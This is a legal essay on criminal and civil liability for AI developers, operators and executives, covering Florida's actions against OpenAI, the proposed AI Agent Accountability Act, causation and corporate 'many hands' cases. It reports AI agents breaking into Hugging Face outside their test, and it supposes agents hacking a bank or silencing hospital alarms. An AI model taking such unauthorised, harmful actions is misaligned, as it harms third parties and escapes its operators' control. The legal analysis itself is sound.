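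Under this definition, the manager who skipped the test would be guilty and the developer with the unknown flaw would not. A jury would still have to decide whether the manager who dismissed the report had fallen far enough below the minimum. "Far" is as vague as "gross", but a published list of unacceptable practices would help jurors judge the manager's conduct.

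## From the model's act to a human being's crime

A developer can be grossly negligent and still not be guilty of manslaughter, because the prosecution must also prove that the negligence caused the death. With a frontier model, the developer's decision is usually separated from the death by a user who misuses the model or an agent that does something nobody told it to do.

### Factual and legal causation

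**Factual causation** means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In *R v White* (1910), a man put cyanide in his mother's drink, but she died of a heart attack before it could take effect. He was guilty of attempted murder, not murder, because she would have died anyway.

This is harder to judge when the defendant failed to do something. Suppose a developer leaves off a filter that stops 70% of requests for help with poisons, and a user gets instructions and kills someone. With the filter on, there was still a 30% chance that he would have got them. In a civil case the victim's family could win, since the filter would probably have stopped him, but a criminal jury would have a reasonable doubt. A determined user would also try again. If he made three attempts, each with the same independent chance of being stopped, the filter would have stopped all three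 only about a third of the time:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

If the developer kept a copy of the model, investigators have an advantage over those in an ordinary case because they can repeat the conversation a thousand times with the filter on. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* points out that a model can respond differently to the same input, so the results would vary. Investigators still would not know what the user would have done after a refusal.

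**Legal causation** is about whether it is fair to attribute the harm to the defendant. Courts consider whether the harm was foreseeable and whether somebody else's decision intervened. In England, the free and informed choice of another adult normally breaks the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the defendant prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction because the man had chosen to inject himself. A developer whose chatbot gave advice to a murderer could similarly argue that the murderer's choice broke the chain.

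American courts are sometimes more flexible. James and Jennifer Crumbley bought their teenage son a gun days before he killed four students in Oxford, Michigan, in 2021, although he was struggling with his mental health. Each parent received a sentence of 10 to 15 years for manslaughter, as Sanchez (2025) recounts in *‘It’s all about what was known and when’*. A state appeals court had let the case go to trial because a jury could find that the shooting was foreseeable. But the Crumbleys were dealing with one boy they knew well. A company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some of them will be violent, but not which ones, unless their conversations reveal it.

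### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student, and were preparing to try him in autumn 2026, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*. ChatGPT records show that he asked when the student union was busiest and how many victims it usually takes to attract media attention. Newsmax's *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry* (2026) reports that he also asked about ammunition and how powerful a gun was at close range.

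Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. He said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." His office relies on the state's aiding and abetting law, under which a person who helps or advises someone to commit a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it.

It is doubtful that ChatGPT would be an accomplice even if it were a person. Florida's standard jury instructions require the helper to have a "conscious intent" that the crime be done. A campus guide who tells a stranger when the student union is busiest may help him plan a shooting, but she is not his accomplice if she has no idea why he is asking. Someone who heard all the questions together might well have become suspicious, but a suspicious person who carelessly keeps answering does not necessarily intend for anyone to be shot.

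Since ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would need to find this intent among the people at OpenAI. The company says that after learning of the shooting, it identified an account believed to be Ikner's and gave the information to the police. This suggests no employee had been following the conversation. OpenAI surely knew that some of its users would commit crimes, but such general knowledge is not enough to prove intent.

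Just Security compares two federal prosecutions that show where the line falls:

- **Backpage** was a website that carried advertisements for prostitution. Its staff edited the advertisements to disguise what they were selling and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own rules. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others.
- **FedEx** delivered drugs for online pharmacies that prosecutors said were illegal, allegedly after repeated warnings from officials. It gave these pharmacies the same service as its other customers. The government dropped the case four days into the trial without explaining why.

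Just Security concludes from these cases that intent is easier to prove if the help was detailed, if it mainly benefited criminals, and if the company had designed its business around serving criminals. OpenAI looks more like FedEx on the last two points, because it offers ChatGPT to everyone and most people use it lawfully. The first point is less clear. ChatGPT wrote answers to one person's questions, which is much more specific than delivering a parcel. But Backpage's employees did the editing themselves and understood what they were editing.

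The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about a terrorist attack. It held that social media companies had not aided the attack merely by providing a general service that terrorists also used. None of these federal cases binds a Florida court interpreting Florida's criminal law, but the required intent is similar.

Florida has subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats of harm, and its policies on reporting possible crimes, from March 2024 to April 2026. According to Mondaq, investigators appear to be looking for internal warnings that the company ignored. A New Mexico jury relied on this sort of evidence when it found Meta civilly liable for harm to children.

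Evidence like this could prove that someone at OpenAI was reckless, but not that anyone wanted a shooting. Prosecutors would therefore have serious difficulty convicting anyone as an accomplice, because an accomplice must have meant to help, though they need not have caused the crime. The evidence would fit a manslaughter charge better, since Florida allows a conviction for culpable negligence. But prosecutors would then have to prove that OpenAI caused the deaths, which would also be very difficult because the gunman made his own decision to shoot.

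Prosecutors might struggle even without a gunman between the developer and the deaths. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto. The prosecution argued that executives knew about the design flaw and didn't fix it because they wanted to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

On 1 June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office said the criminal investigation was ongoing, and no charges appear to have been filed by mid-November. In September, Uthmeier said he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). He may doubt that existing law is enough, or simply want a tougher law.

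### The civil suit against Sam Altman

Florida has also brought a civil case against five OpenAI entities and Altman himself. The *Complaint* (2026), which the Florida Attorney General's Office filed in Highlands County on 1 June, alleges that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted. The state is suing under its law against deceptive and unfair business practices and for public nuisance. It also makes product liability and negligence claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). None of these claims requires proof that OpenAI intended a shooting.

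To hold Altman liable, the state generally has to show that he took part in the wrongdoing or directed it, because being chief executive does not make him liable for everything his company does. It therefore alleges that he "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment, and that he personally chose which features went into production. It also relies on his alleged participation to justify suing him, a Californian, in a Florida court.

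Florida calls Altman's conduct "reckless and willful" and accuses him of "utter disregard for the risk to human life". These phrases would suit a manslaughter charge, but this is a civil case and he cannot go to prison if he loses. The state has not yet proved any of its claims. An email in which he approved a feature after his staff warned him about it would be much stronger evidence than proof that he generally ran the company.

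On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models, as Kveglis (2026) reports in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. The request is part of the June case, according to WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). Under the request, OpenAI could resume development with safety guardrails approved by a third party. Florida also wants to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state and from advertising it as safe or reliable. The law firm Dickinson Wright discussed the request on 9 November in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) and reported no ruling.

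### When nobody ordered the intrusion

An agent's decision is less likely than a user's to break the chain of causation, because the agent is not a responsible adult. Dogs are a closer comparison. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the California Supreme Court considered the case of a woman whose two large dogs had killed a neighbour in the hallway of their building. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other animals about 30 times before. Professionals had told her to muzzle and train them, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. The court said that she could be guilty of murder if she knew that her conduct endangered someone's life. The crime lay in her decision to take the dogs out, so her guilt did not depend on what the dogs intended.

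A developer that keeps running an agent after 30 dangerous incidents would be in a similar position if the agent then killed someone. But prosecutors have been cautious in cases involving machines. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, they found no basis for charging the company, but they did charge the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show.

Hacking law is less flexible than the law of homicide because it makes the intruder's intention part of the offence. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking, punishes a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information. The Act also covers people who recklessly damage a computer, but only if they accessed it intentionally.

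The OpenAI staff who started the July test intended the agents to break into machines set up for that purpose. According to the company, nobody intended them to enter Hugging Face. A prosecutor could not rely on the rule from murder cases that, when someone shoots at one person and kills another, transfers the intention from the target to the victim. Breaking into your own test machine is not a crime, so there is no criminal intention to transfer.

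The Act works better when a human being wanted the agent to get in:

- **A direct order.** A salesman tells an agent to copy a rival's customer list from a private server. The agent is his tool, and he is as guilty as if he had typed the commands himself.
- **A hint.** He asks for the list "however you can get it" and suspects that the agent will hack the server. A prosecutor could argue that he deliberately avoided learning the truth, but would need good evidence of what he suspected.
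- **A discovery.** His manager finds the agent already inside the rival's server and lets it continue because the files look useful. She did not intend the original intrusion, but from then on she arguably intends the access. If she is merely slow to shut the agent down, she probably does not.

A victim who loses at least $5,000 can also sue under the Act, but must still prove that someone violated it. The Act rules out civil claims for negligent software design, so Hugging Face would have to rely mainly on state tort law to argue that OpenAI had built its agents carelessly.

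### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to deal with this problem. Reports differ on whether they had formally introduced it. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that they had, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reported a day later that they had announced plans to do so. Dickinson Wright was still discussing it as a proposal on 9 November. Even if Congress passes the Act, prosecutors could not charge anyone under its new offences for the July intrusion, because the Constitution bars Congress from criminalising conduct retroactively.

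The bill would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss", in MeriTalk's words. This is ambiguous because recklessness is a state of mind, and criminal law doesn't recognise an agent as having one.

One interpretation is that the operator must have been reckless. Hawley seems to mean this, since he has said his legislation would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Alternatively, a court could ask whether the agent's behaviour would have been reckless if a human had done it. The operator would then need to know only that they were running an agent, as almost every operator does.

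Suppose an accountant uses a popular AI agent to match invoices with payments, and it breaks into a bank's computer to find a missing record. If the law requires the accountant herself to be reckless, she is innocent unless she knew there was a serious risk of a break-in. If only the agent's behaviour has to look reckless, she could be guilty even though she did nothing unusual. Courts are reluctant to punish people this severely without fault, so they would probably prefer the first interpretation, but Congress should make it explicit in the statute.

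**Developers.** A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking when it "knew, or had reason to know" of the agent's hacking capabilities. Hawley's own descriptions, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, are narrower. The difference matters for a developer that never tested its new agent for hacking, although its previous agent was good at it:

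| Description | Required state of mind | Untested agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley on corporate liability: agents designed "in a reckless fashion" | The developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it | Liable only if it realised the danger |
| Hawley on criminal charges: companies that know what their agents can do | The developer knew of the capability | Guilty only if it realised that the new agent could hack |
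| MeriTalk on the bill: "knew, or had reason to know" | The developer had information that pointed to the capability | Probably guilty if its safeguards were inadequate |

In American tort law, a person has "reason to know" something if they already have information from which a reasonable person would infer it. "Should know" is broader and can include what they would have discovered by doing their job properly. If Congress used "reason to know" in the usual sense, a developer that ran no tests and had no other warning could escape criminal liability, much as the optometrist Honey Rose did in England.

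Few frontier developers could now claim they had no warning. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI tests whether its agents can hack and says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about the agents' behaviour. A case against such a company would depend almost entirely on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

That is a test of ordinary negligence. The reported wording does not require a gross departure from proper care, so the bill could criminalize a mistake that today would lead only to a claim for damages.

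Congress has made negligence a crime before. Under the Clean Water Act, negligently discharging pollutants carries up to one year in prison for a first offence. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a federal appeals court held that ordinary negligence was enough and upheld the conviction of a railway supervisor after a worker's digger broke an oil pipeline in Alaska. But the Clean Water Act offence is minor by federal standards. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows up to ten years for a first offence of deliberately damaging computers, which would be far too severe for someone who merely chose the wrong safeguard. It would be better to keep "reasonable safeguards" as the standard for civil claims and require gross negligence for a conviction.

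Federal and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. A lawsuit could be more useful than a prosecution, because a court could stop a dangerous system before it did more damage. Lawsuits would help much less if "hacking offence" kept its present meaning, since the attorney general would again have to prove that somebody intended the access. The words "attempt" and "conspire" add little in cases of carelessness, because people cannot normally attempt or agree to be careless.

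Murphy says the bill "forces the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison time", but MeriTalk mentions liability only for operators and developers. The developer of a frontier model is normally a company, and convicting a company does not send its chief executive to prison.

A prosecutor could charge an executive who personally made the decisive choice, such as removing a safeguard, if the law treated that person as a developer too. An executive who intentionally helped with a hacking offence could be an accomplice. But one who approved a budget without asking about safeguards might not be criminally liable unless the bill or a court made executives answerable for offences they had the power to prevent. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, expressly applies its criminal penalties to certain company decision-makers.

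### Should the toolmaker answer?

The day before announcing the bill, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. He invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Hawley compared AI agents to other products and said their makers should be responsible if reckless design led an agent to crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. Other Republicans were more worried about falling behind China. Democrats wanted compulsory safety standards, and Richard Blumenthal said the safety commitments that AI executives had just signed at the White House were unenforceable. The senators did not agree on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

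The law professor Paul Ohm saw a role for criminal law but put more emphasis on civil remedies. He said that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already be used against AI companies. He also proposed letting victims sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an agent commits a cyberattack, and recommended strict liability if an AI-related attack causes death or serious physical injury. Strict liability is attractive for compensating victims, but it would be unfair to imprison people on that basis.

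Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that agents work too fast and produce too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. This makes criminal cases harder to prove, because there may be no employee who saw the warning signs. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research recommended preserving agents' written reasoning. Those records would help investigators work out what an agent did and why, though not what its developer had expected.

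A common objection to laws like Hawley's is that the person who commits a crime should answer for it, not whoever made the tool. Matthew Galeotti, then a senior official at the US Department of Justice, took this view in August 2025 when he said "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime." He was talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, but said the law was the same for other technologies.

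The argument against prosecuting toolmakers is roughly that users choose their own crimes, toolmakers cannot control them, and fear of prosecution would keep useful tools off the market. This is convincing for a kitchen knife, and for an AI model when the user tells it a plausible lie. If a poisoner says he is a novelist and asks which toxins a Victorian murderer would have used, it would be harsh to punish the developer for the model's answer.

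That argument is less convincing when the developer still controls the tool. A knife maker does not know what its customers are cutting, whereas OpenAI runs ChatGPT on computers it controls and can monitor conversations and close accounts, at least when something alerts it. Holding a careless developer responsible also does not excuse the user, just as Michigan convicted both Crumbley parents and their son.

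The objection hardly applies to an agent that breaks into a computer by itself, because there may be no other wrongdoer. If the operator used the agent sensibly, that leaves only the people who built and tested it. They may be innocent too, but they cannot defend themselves by blaming the operator.

Companies are also using contracts to shift responsibility. Dickinson Wright describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms could decide which company pays for the damage, but they cannot transfer a developer's criminal liability to its customer.

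### Punishing the danger instead of the harm

Legislators could avoid many causation problems with an endangerment offence, which criminalises creating a serious risk, whether or not harm follows. The Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". In Florida, exposing someone to injury through culpable negligence is a minor offence with a maximum sentence of 60 days in jail.

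The Uber case shows how prosecutors can use such an offence even when someone has died. They first charged the backup driver with negligent homicide, but in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

In the earlier example, a manager dismisses a report that a hospital agent sometimes shuts down patient alarms. If a nurse happens to notice the silence each time and nobody dies, the manager cannot be guilty of manslaughter, even though his decision was just as bad as if a patient had died. He could be guilty of reckless endangerment if he realised how serious the risk was. For that offence, the prosecution would not have to prove that a working alarm would have saved any particular patient.

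The prosecution would still have to prove that the defendant's decision created the danger, and what he knew about it. An ordinary endangerment offence covers only physical danger to people, so it would not apply to the theft of code from Hugging Face. Many cases would never come to light, because there would be no victim to report them.

Legislators also need to decide whether a conviction should require proof that someone was actually in danger. Drink-driving laws do not require this. A drunk driver on an empty road is guilty because driving drunk is dangerous in general. An offence of releasing a model without a required test would work the same way, so its penalty should be modest unless the prosecution also proves actual danger.

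Italy's Law 132 of 2025 takes the narrower approach. In Article 24, parliament instructed the government to create one or more offences of failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. The failure must create a concrete danger to life, public or individual safety, or national security. The offences are to cover intentional and negligent failures, and under the general rules of Italian criminal law, negligence need not be gross.

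The article does not create these offences itself. The government had twelve months from 10 October 2025, when the law came into force, to issue the necessary decrees. It is unclear whether the government met that deadline, and nobody can be convicted of such an offence until a decree is in force. The law directly created a separate crime of harming someone by spreading AI-made or AI-altered images, video or audio of them without their consent, punishable by one to five years in prison. That crime applies to the person who spreads the fake and does not cover a developer's failure to make a model safe.

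Article 24 also instructs the government to clarify when individuals are criminally responsible for offences involving AI, taking account of how much control they actually had over the system. Hundreds of people may each have controlled a small part of a frontier model.

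## Finding the person at fault inside a company

When many people each contribute a little to a harm, it can be difficult to find one who was at fault. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about governments, where so many officials shape a policy that it is hard "even in principle" to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask what each official had caused, and whether they had acted freely and knowingly. He rejected the usual answers, which were to blame whoever was at the top or the organisation as a whole.

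In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson suggests looking for the person at fault by describing the outcome narrowly. Even if no one person caused an oil spill, someone decided to skip a particular safety check. He is also sceptical of managers who plead ignorance, because subordinates cut corners in familiar ways and a competent manager should expect it. But he thinks individual blame has limits, because the faults of everyone involved in a disaster may add up to much less than the harm.

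*Accountability in a computerized society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) applied the problem of many hands to software. No single person makes all the decisions, separate groups write different parts of a program, the program depends on other programs, and the hardware may be faulty too. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, finds the problem worse in machine learning. Different groups may choose the data, train the model, test it and monitor it, and they often repeat these steps many times. Many companies also start from a model that somebody else trained, which adds that model's developers to the people who may have contributed to a harm. Still, Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem.

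### Four versions of the problem

**No one knew enough.** Sometimes the danger would have stayed hidden even if everyone in the company had pooled what they knew. In that case there may be no one to blame, unless somebody had a duty to find out. Nissenbaum warned that developers abuse this excuse by treating bugs as unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues point out that the excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because even a well-trained model makes some errors. But what counts as unavoidable changes over time, because once a good tool exists for finding a certain kind of fault, it becomes careless not to use it.

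**Knowledge of a danger can be split among employees.** Engineers at General Motors knew for years that a weak ignition switch could cut the power in a moving car. According to the company's 2014 investigation, they treated this as an inconvenience because they did not realise that losing power also disabled the airbags. Other employees knew that airbags were failing in crashes but did not know why. To convict an individual, a prosecutor needs one person who knew enough of the facts, or whose job was to connect them.

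**The person who knows about a danger may lack the power to stop it.** David Lochridge, for example, warned about the *Titan* submersible but could not prevent its dives. An employee who reports a danger to the right person and is overruled has usually done their duty. If the warning was clear, the fault lies with whoever overruled them.

**Nobody told the person with power.** A middle manager may have softened a report, or the executive may have made it obvious that bad news was unwelcome. Thompson notes that people with the power to fix a defect often should have known about it, but in criminal law "should have known" supports a charge of negligence at most. OpenAI's account of June 2026 is close to this version, because its leaders did not grasp what the message board meant, and it is unclear how much anyone had told them.

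The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish a "responsibility void", in which no one involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which several people are responsible for different features of it. A void is most likely when no one knew enough. Responsibility is more likely to be fragmented when each person knew a part, or when some people had the knowledge and others had the power. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), also by Braham and van Hees, argues that others have been too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible.

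Moral responsibility for a failure can probably be divided among several people, but divided responsibility is awkward for criminal law. Five people who each made a modest mistake may all deserve some blame, even if none of them fell far enough below the standard of care to be grossly negligent.

### One model from data to release

Suppose a developer releases a model, and four months later a user with little technical skill uses it to shut down the pumps at a water company. A hospital loses its supply and two patients die. Inside the developer, the model's history looks like this:

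| Step | What happened | Who decided | Record | Version of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The company bought an archive of code that included manuals for industrial pumps | Head of the data team | Contract, list of datasets | No one knew enough to predict what the model would learn |
| Training | Engineers added hacking exercises to improve its general problem-solving | Research lead | Settings, logs, saved copies of the model | Everyone knew a part: the engineers had not heard about the manuals |
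| Evaluation | The model disabled a simulated pump in 4 of 20 attempts. The tester noted that customers would have better tools than she had given it | The tester, but only on how to run the test | Test report | The person who knew had no power |
| Safety review | A committee read a summary that gave the result but left out the tester's note. It recommended release with a filter | The committee, which could only advise | Summary, minutes | Everyone knew a part |
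| Security | Staff warned that the company could monitor only a tenth of conversations | Head of security, within a budget that others had set | Monitoring logs, list of known gaps | The person who knew had no power |
| Launch | The chief executive read one page, which called the risk acceptable, and approved the release | Chief executive | Approval email | Nobody told the person with power |

A prosecutor would probably start with the approval email, because it is easy to find and has one name on it. But it is weak evidence of gross negligence, because the chief executive relied on a committee of experts and the one-page summary she read gave her no reason to worry. The case against her would be stronger if she had demanded such a short summary to avoid seeing the details.

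The omitted note is a more promising lead because a particular person wrote the summary, even if nobody can say who caused the deaths. A product manager who cut the note to save space was careless, but one who cut it for fear that the committee would delay the launch deliberately misled his colleagues. The summary looks the same either way, so investigators would need his drafts and messages to tell the difference.

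Thompson's advice to describe the fault narrowly makes causation harder to prove in a criminal trial. The prosecutor would have to show that the committee would have delayed the release if it had read the note, that the chief executive would have agreed, and that the delay would have prevented the attack.

An AI system might also have written the summary, in which case no person left anything out. Cooper and colleagues recount that Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet contributes to the death but intends nothing. The company could not excuse itself by blaming the system, but a prosecutor would have to look for fault in whoever decided to rely on the system's summaries without checking them.

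### Four prosecution histories

Other industries show what happens when prosecutors try to name individuals. These are the main people they charged in four well-known cases:

| Case | Accused | Position | Main accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Robert Kaluza | BP supervisor on the rig | Manslaughter, negligent pollution | No manslaughter trial; acquittal on pollution |
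| | Donald Vidrine | BP supervisor on the rig | Manslaughter, negligent pollution | No manslaughter trial; guilty plea to pollution, 10 months' probation |
| | David Rainey | BP executive | Understating the size of the spill | Acquittal |
| | Kurt Mix | BP engineer | Mishandling evidence | Conviction, later overturned; guilty plea to a minor charge |
| Volkswagen, exposed in 2015 | James Liang | Engineer | Conspiracy to deceive US regulators and customers | Guilty plea, 40 months in prison |
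| | Oliver Schmidt | Manager who dealt with US regulators | Conspiracy, breach of clean air law | Guilty plea, 7 years in prison |
| | Jens Hadler | Head of diesel-engine development | Fraud | 4½ years in prison |
| | Hanno Jelden | Manager, engine electronics | Fraud | 2 years and 7 months in prison |
| | Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Senior development manager | Fraud | 15 months, suspended |
| | Thorsten D. | Emissions specialist | Fraud | 22 months, suspended |
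| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Mark Forkner | Chief technical pilot | Deceiving the aviation regulator | Acquittal |
| Uber test car, 2018 | Backup driver | Test operator | Negligent homicide | Guilty plea to endangerment, 3 years' probation |

An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge spill. Prosecutors said Kaluza and Vidrine had botched a pressure test before the explosion, according to The Washington Times (2016). They charged each man with 11 counts of involuntary manslaughter and 11 of seaman's manslaughter, which applies to ship's officers.

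A judge dismissed the seaman's manslaughter counts, as Raymond reported in *Ex-BP Supervisors Win Dismissal of Some Manslaughter Charges*. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015 because the two men's jobs did not concern the operation, maintenance or navigation of a ship. The government then dropped the other manslaughter counts after deciding the case did not meet the criteria for gross negligence, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Former BP rig supervisor found not guilty in oil spill case*. That left a misdemeanour pollution charge, and a jury acquitted Kaluza of it in about an hour, according to The Maritime Executive's *Macondo Well Supervisor Cleared of Charges* (2016).

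Insurance Journal's *Jury Clears BP Manager of Clean Water Act Charge* (2016) noted that prosecutors had charged nobody in BP's onshore chain of command for the well and that no individual had gone to jail. Yet Thompson reads the findings of the national commission on the spill as showing many mistakes that investigators could have traced to particular people or small groups, including some who had both the knowledge and the authority to act differently. BP itself pleaded guilty to 11 counts of seaman's manslaughter, an offence that the courts said did not apply to its supervisors.

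**Volkswagen** sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Liang pleaded guilty in the United States in 2016, and Schmidt in 2017. In Germany, a court in Braunschweig convicted four more former managers and engineers on 26 May 2025, after a trial of nearly four years. The defendants could still appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports the prison terms of Hadler and Jelden, and RetailWire's *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Slammed With Prison Time Over $30 Billion Diesel Emissions Scandal* gives the suspended sentences.

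Prosecutors have had mixed success against senior executives. Rupert Stadler, former chief executive of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, pleaded guilty to fraud in Munich in 2023 and received a suspended sentence. He admitted that he had suspected the engines might be rigged and had let sales continue. Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive when the scandal broke, denies wrongdoing. His trial in Braunschweig opened in 2024 but soon stopped without a verdict because of his health.

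**Boeing.** Forkner worked with the Federal Aviation Administration to decide how much training pilots needed for the 737 MAX. Prosecutors alleged that he hid that the plane's automatic flight-control system had become more powerful, so that airlines would not have to pay for extra training. They had a 2016 message that seemed damning, in which he told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him in less than two hours. Prosecutors charged nobody else at Boeing.

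Federal investigators found that the backup driver's inattention was the probable cause of the crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, but they also criticised Uber. The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not correctly identify her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever the computer was driving, and had reduced the crew in each test car from two people to one. The people who made those decisions faced no charges.

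### Deception and carelessness

Perhaps prosecutors succeed when the accused deceived somebody and left written proof. All four prison sentences were for Volkswagen's deception, which fits this pattern well. The two people who admitted carelessness, Vidrine and the Uber driver, received probation for minor offences. People died in three of the four cases, but none of these prosecutions ended in a conviction for manslaughter or negligent homicide.

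Charges of deception do not always lead to convictions, and juries acquitted both Forkner and Rainey of them. Forkner's message included the word "lied" but also "unknowingly", and what he had failed to tell the regulator could have been an honest omission. Volkswagen's software was much harder to explain innocently. There is no good reason to program a car to run more cleanly whenever it detects a test, so the code was evidence of a plan to cheat.

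Having many people involved seems to help prosecutors in a large fraud, because many people have to know the secret and each is a potential witness, whereas in a case about carelessness each person may know too little to be guilty. Liang, for example, cooperated with the American investigators. Forkner's prosecutors, by contrast, alleged a deception that depended largely on one man's state of mind.

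Four cases cannot prove much, especially famous ones from two legal systems. The pattern also follows partly from the definition of fraud, which requires deception, so a prosecutor who can prove only carelessness has to charge something else. Still, the pattern suggests that a frontier developer's employee who falsifies a test result for a regulator faces far more danger under existing criminal law than one who honestly fails to run a good test.

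### Scapegoats and crumple zones

Scapegoating means putting all the blame on one party when several deserve it. People usually worry that a company will scapegoat a junior employee, but the company can also be the scapegoat.

The second argument, from the law professor Brandon Garrett's *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, is that a company can take the blame and pay the fine while the guilty individuals go free. Garrett studied agreements between 2001 and 2014 in which US federal prosecutors settled a criminal case against a company without convicting it. Individuals were charged in only 34% of these cases, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*. In one of Garrett's examples, General Motors settled a case about concealing defects that had killed more than a hundred people, and prosecutors charged no employees.

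Justice Department policy was that culpable individuals should escape prosecution "only rarely". The 34% figure shows that punishing a company does not usually lead to punishing a person. It does not show how often prosecutors broke the policy, because in some cases there may have been no individual whose guilt they could prove. It also excludes companies that never settled. Garrett wants prosecutors to keep pursuing companies and to use the settlements to pursue individuals as well.

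The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned about the people closest to the machine. In a 2019 paper she introduced the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. When an automated system fails, the blame falls on a human operator who had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

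The Uber driver is an obvious example, although she was not blameless. Watching the road was her job, and a driver who had done so might have saved Herzberg's life. Elish's idea is therefore a better reason to investigate the people above an operator than to acquit the operator. A useful test is what the operator could realistically have done with the time, information and authority available. An employee who has to approve several hundred actions by AI agents every hour can hardly be at fault for misreading one, but whoever set that workload may be.

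The search for who is at fault can also end too soon, with the head of the company. Thompson observes that when a leader says they take full responsibility, people often stop looking for anyone else, and the leader rarely suffers much. After an AI disaster, a chief executive's public apology could satisfy journalists while the person who suppressed a warning kept their job.

### Are frontier developers easier to investigate?

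Frontier developers may have less of a many-hands problem than oil companies or carmakers, because they release only a few major models a year, write long reports about each one, and leave the final decision to one or two people. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules support much of this.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to release a model and accepts any remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation but cannot block a release. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. The board can reverse the release decision, and OpenAI (2025) says a board committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

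Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the "ultimate determination" on deployment to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They receive a written risk report with colleagues' criticisms attached, then send the report and criticisms to the board. At least 200 employees get an unredacted copy of the final report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are already creating the danger, the board and a separate trust must also approve the report.

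These rules would help a prosecutor in the water company example. The chief executive could not claim that the committee had made the decision. The committee's papers would also show whether it had received the tester's note, and a missing warning would be harder to hide with 200 readers. But Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, not with each release, so the most detailed record may date from before or after the decision.

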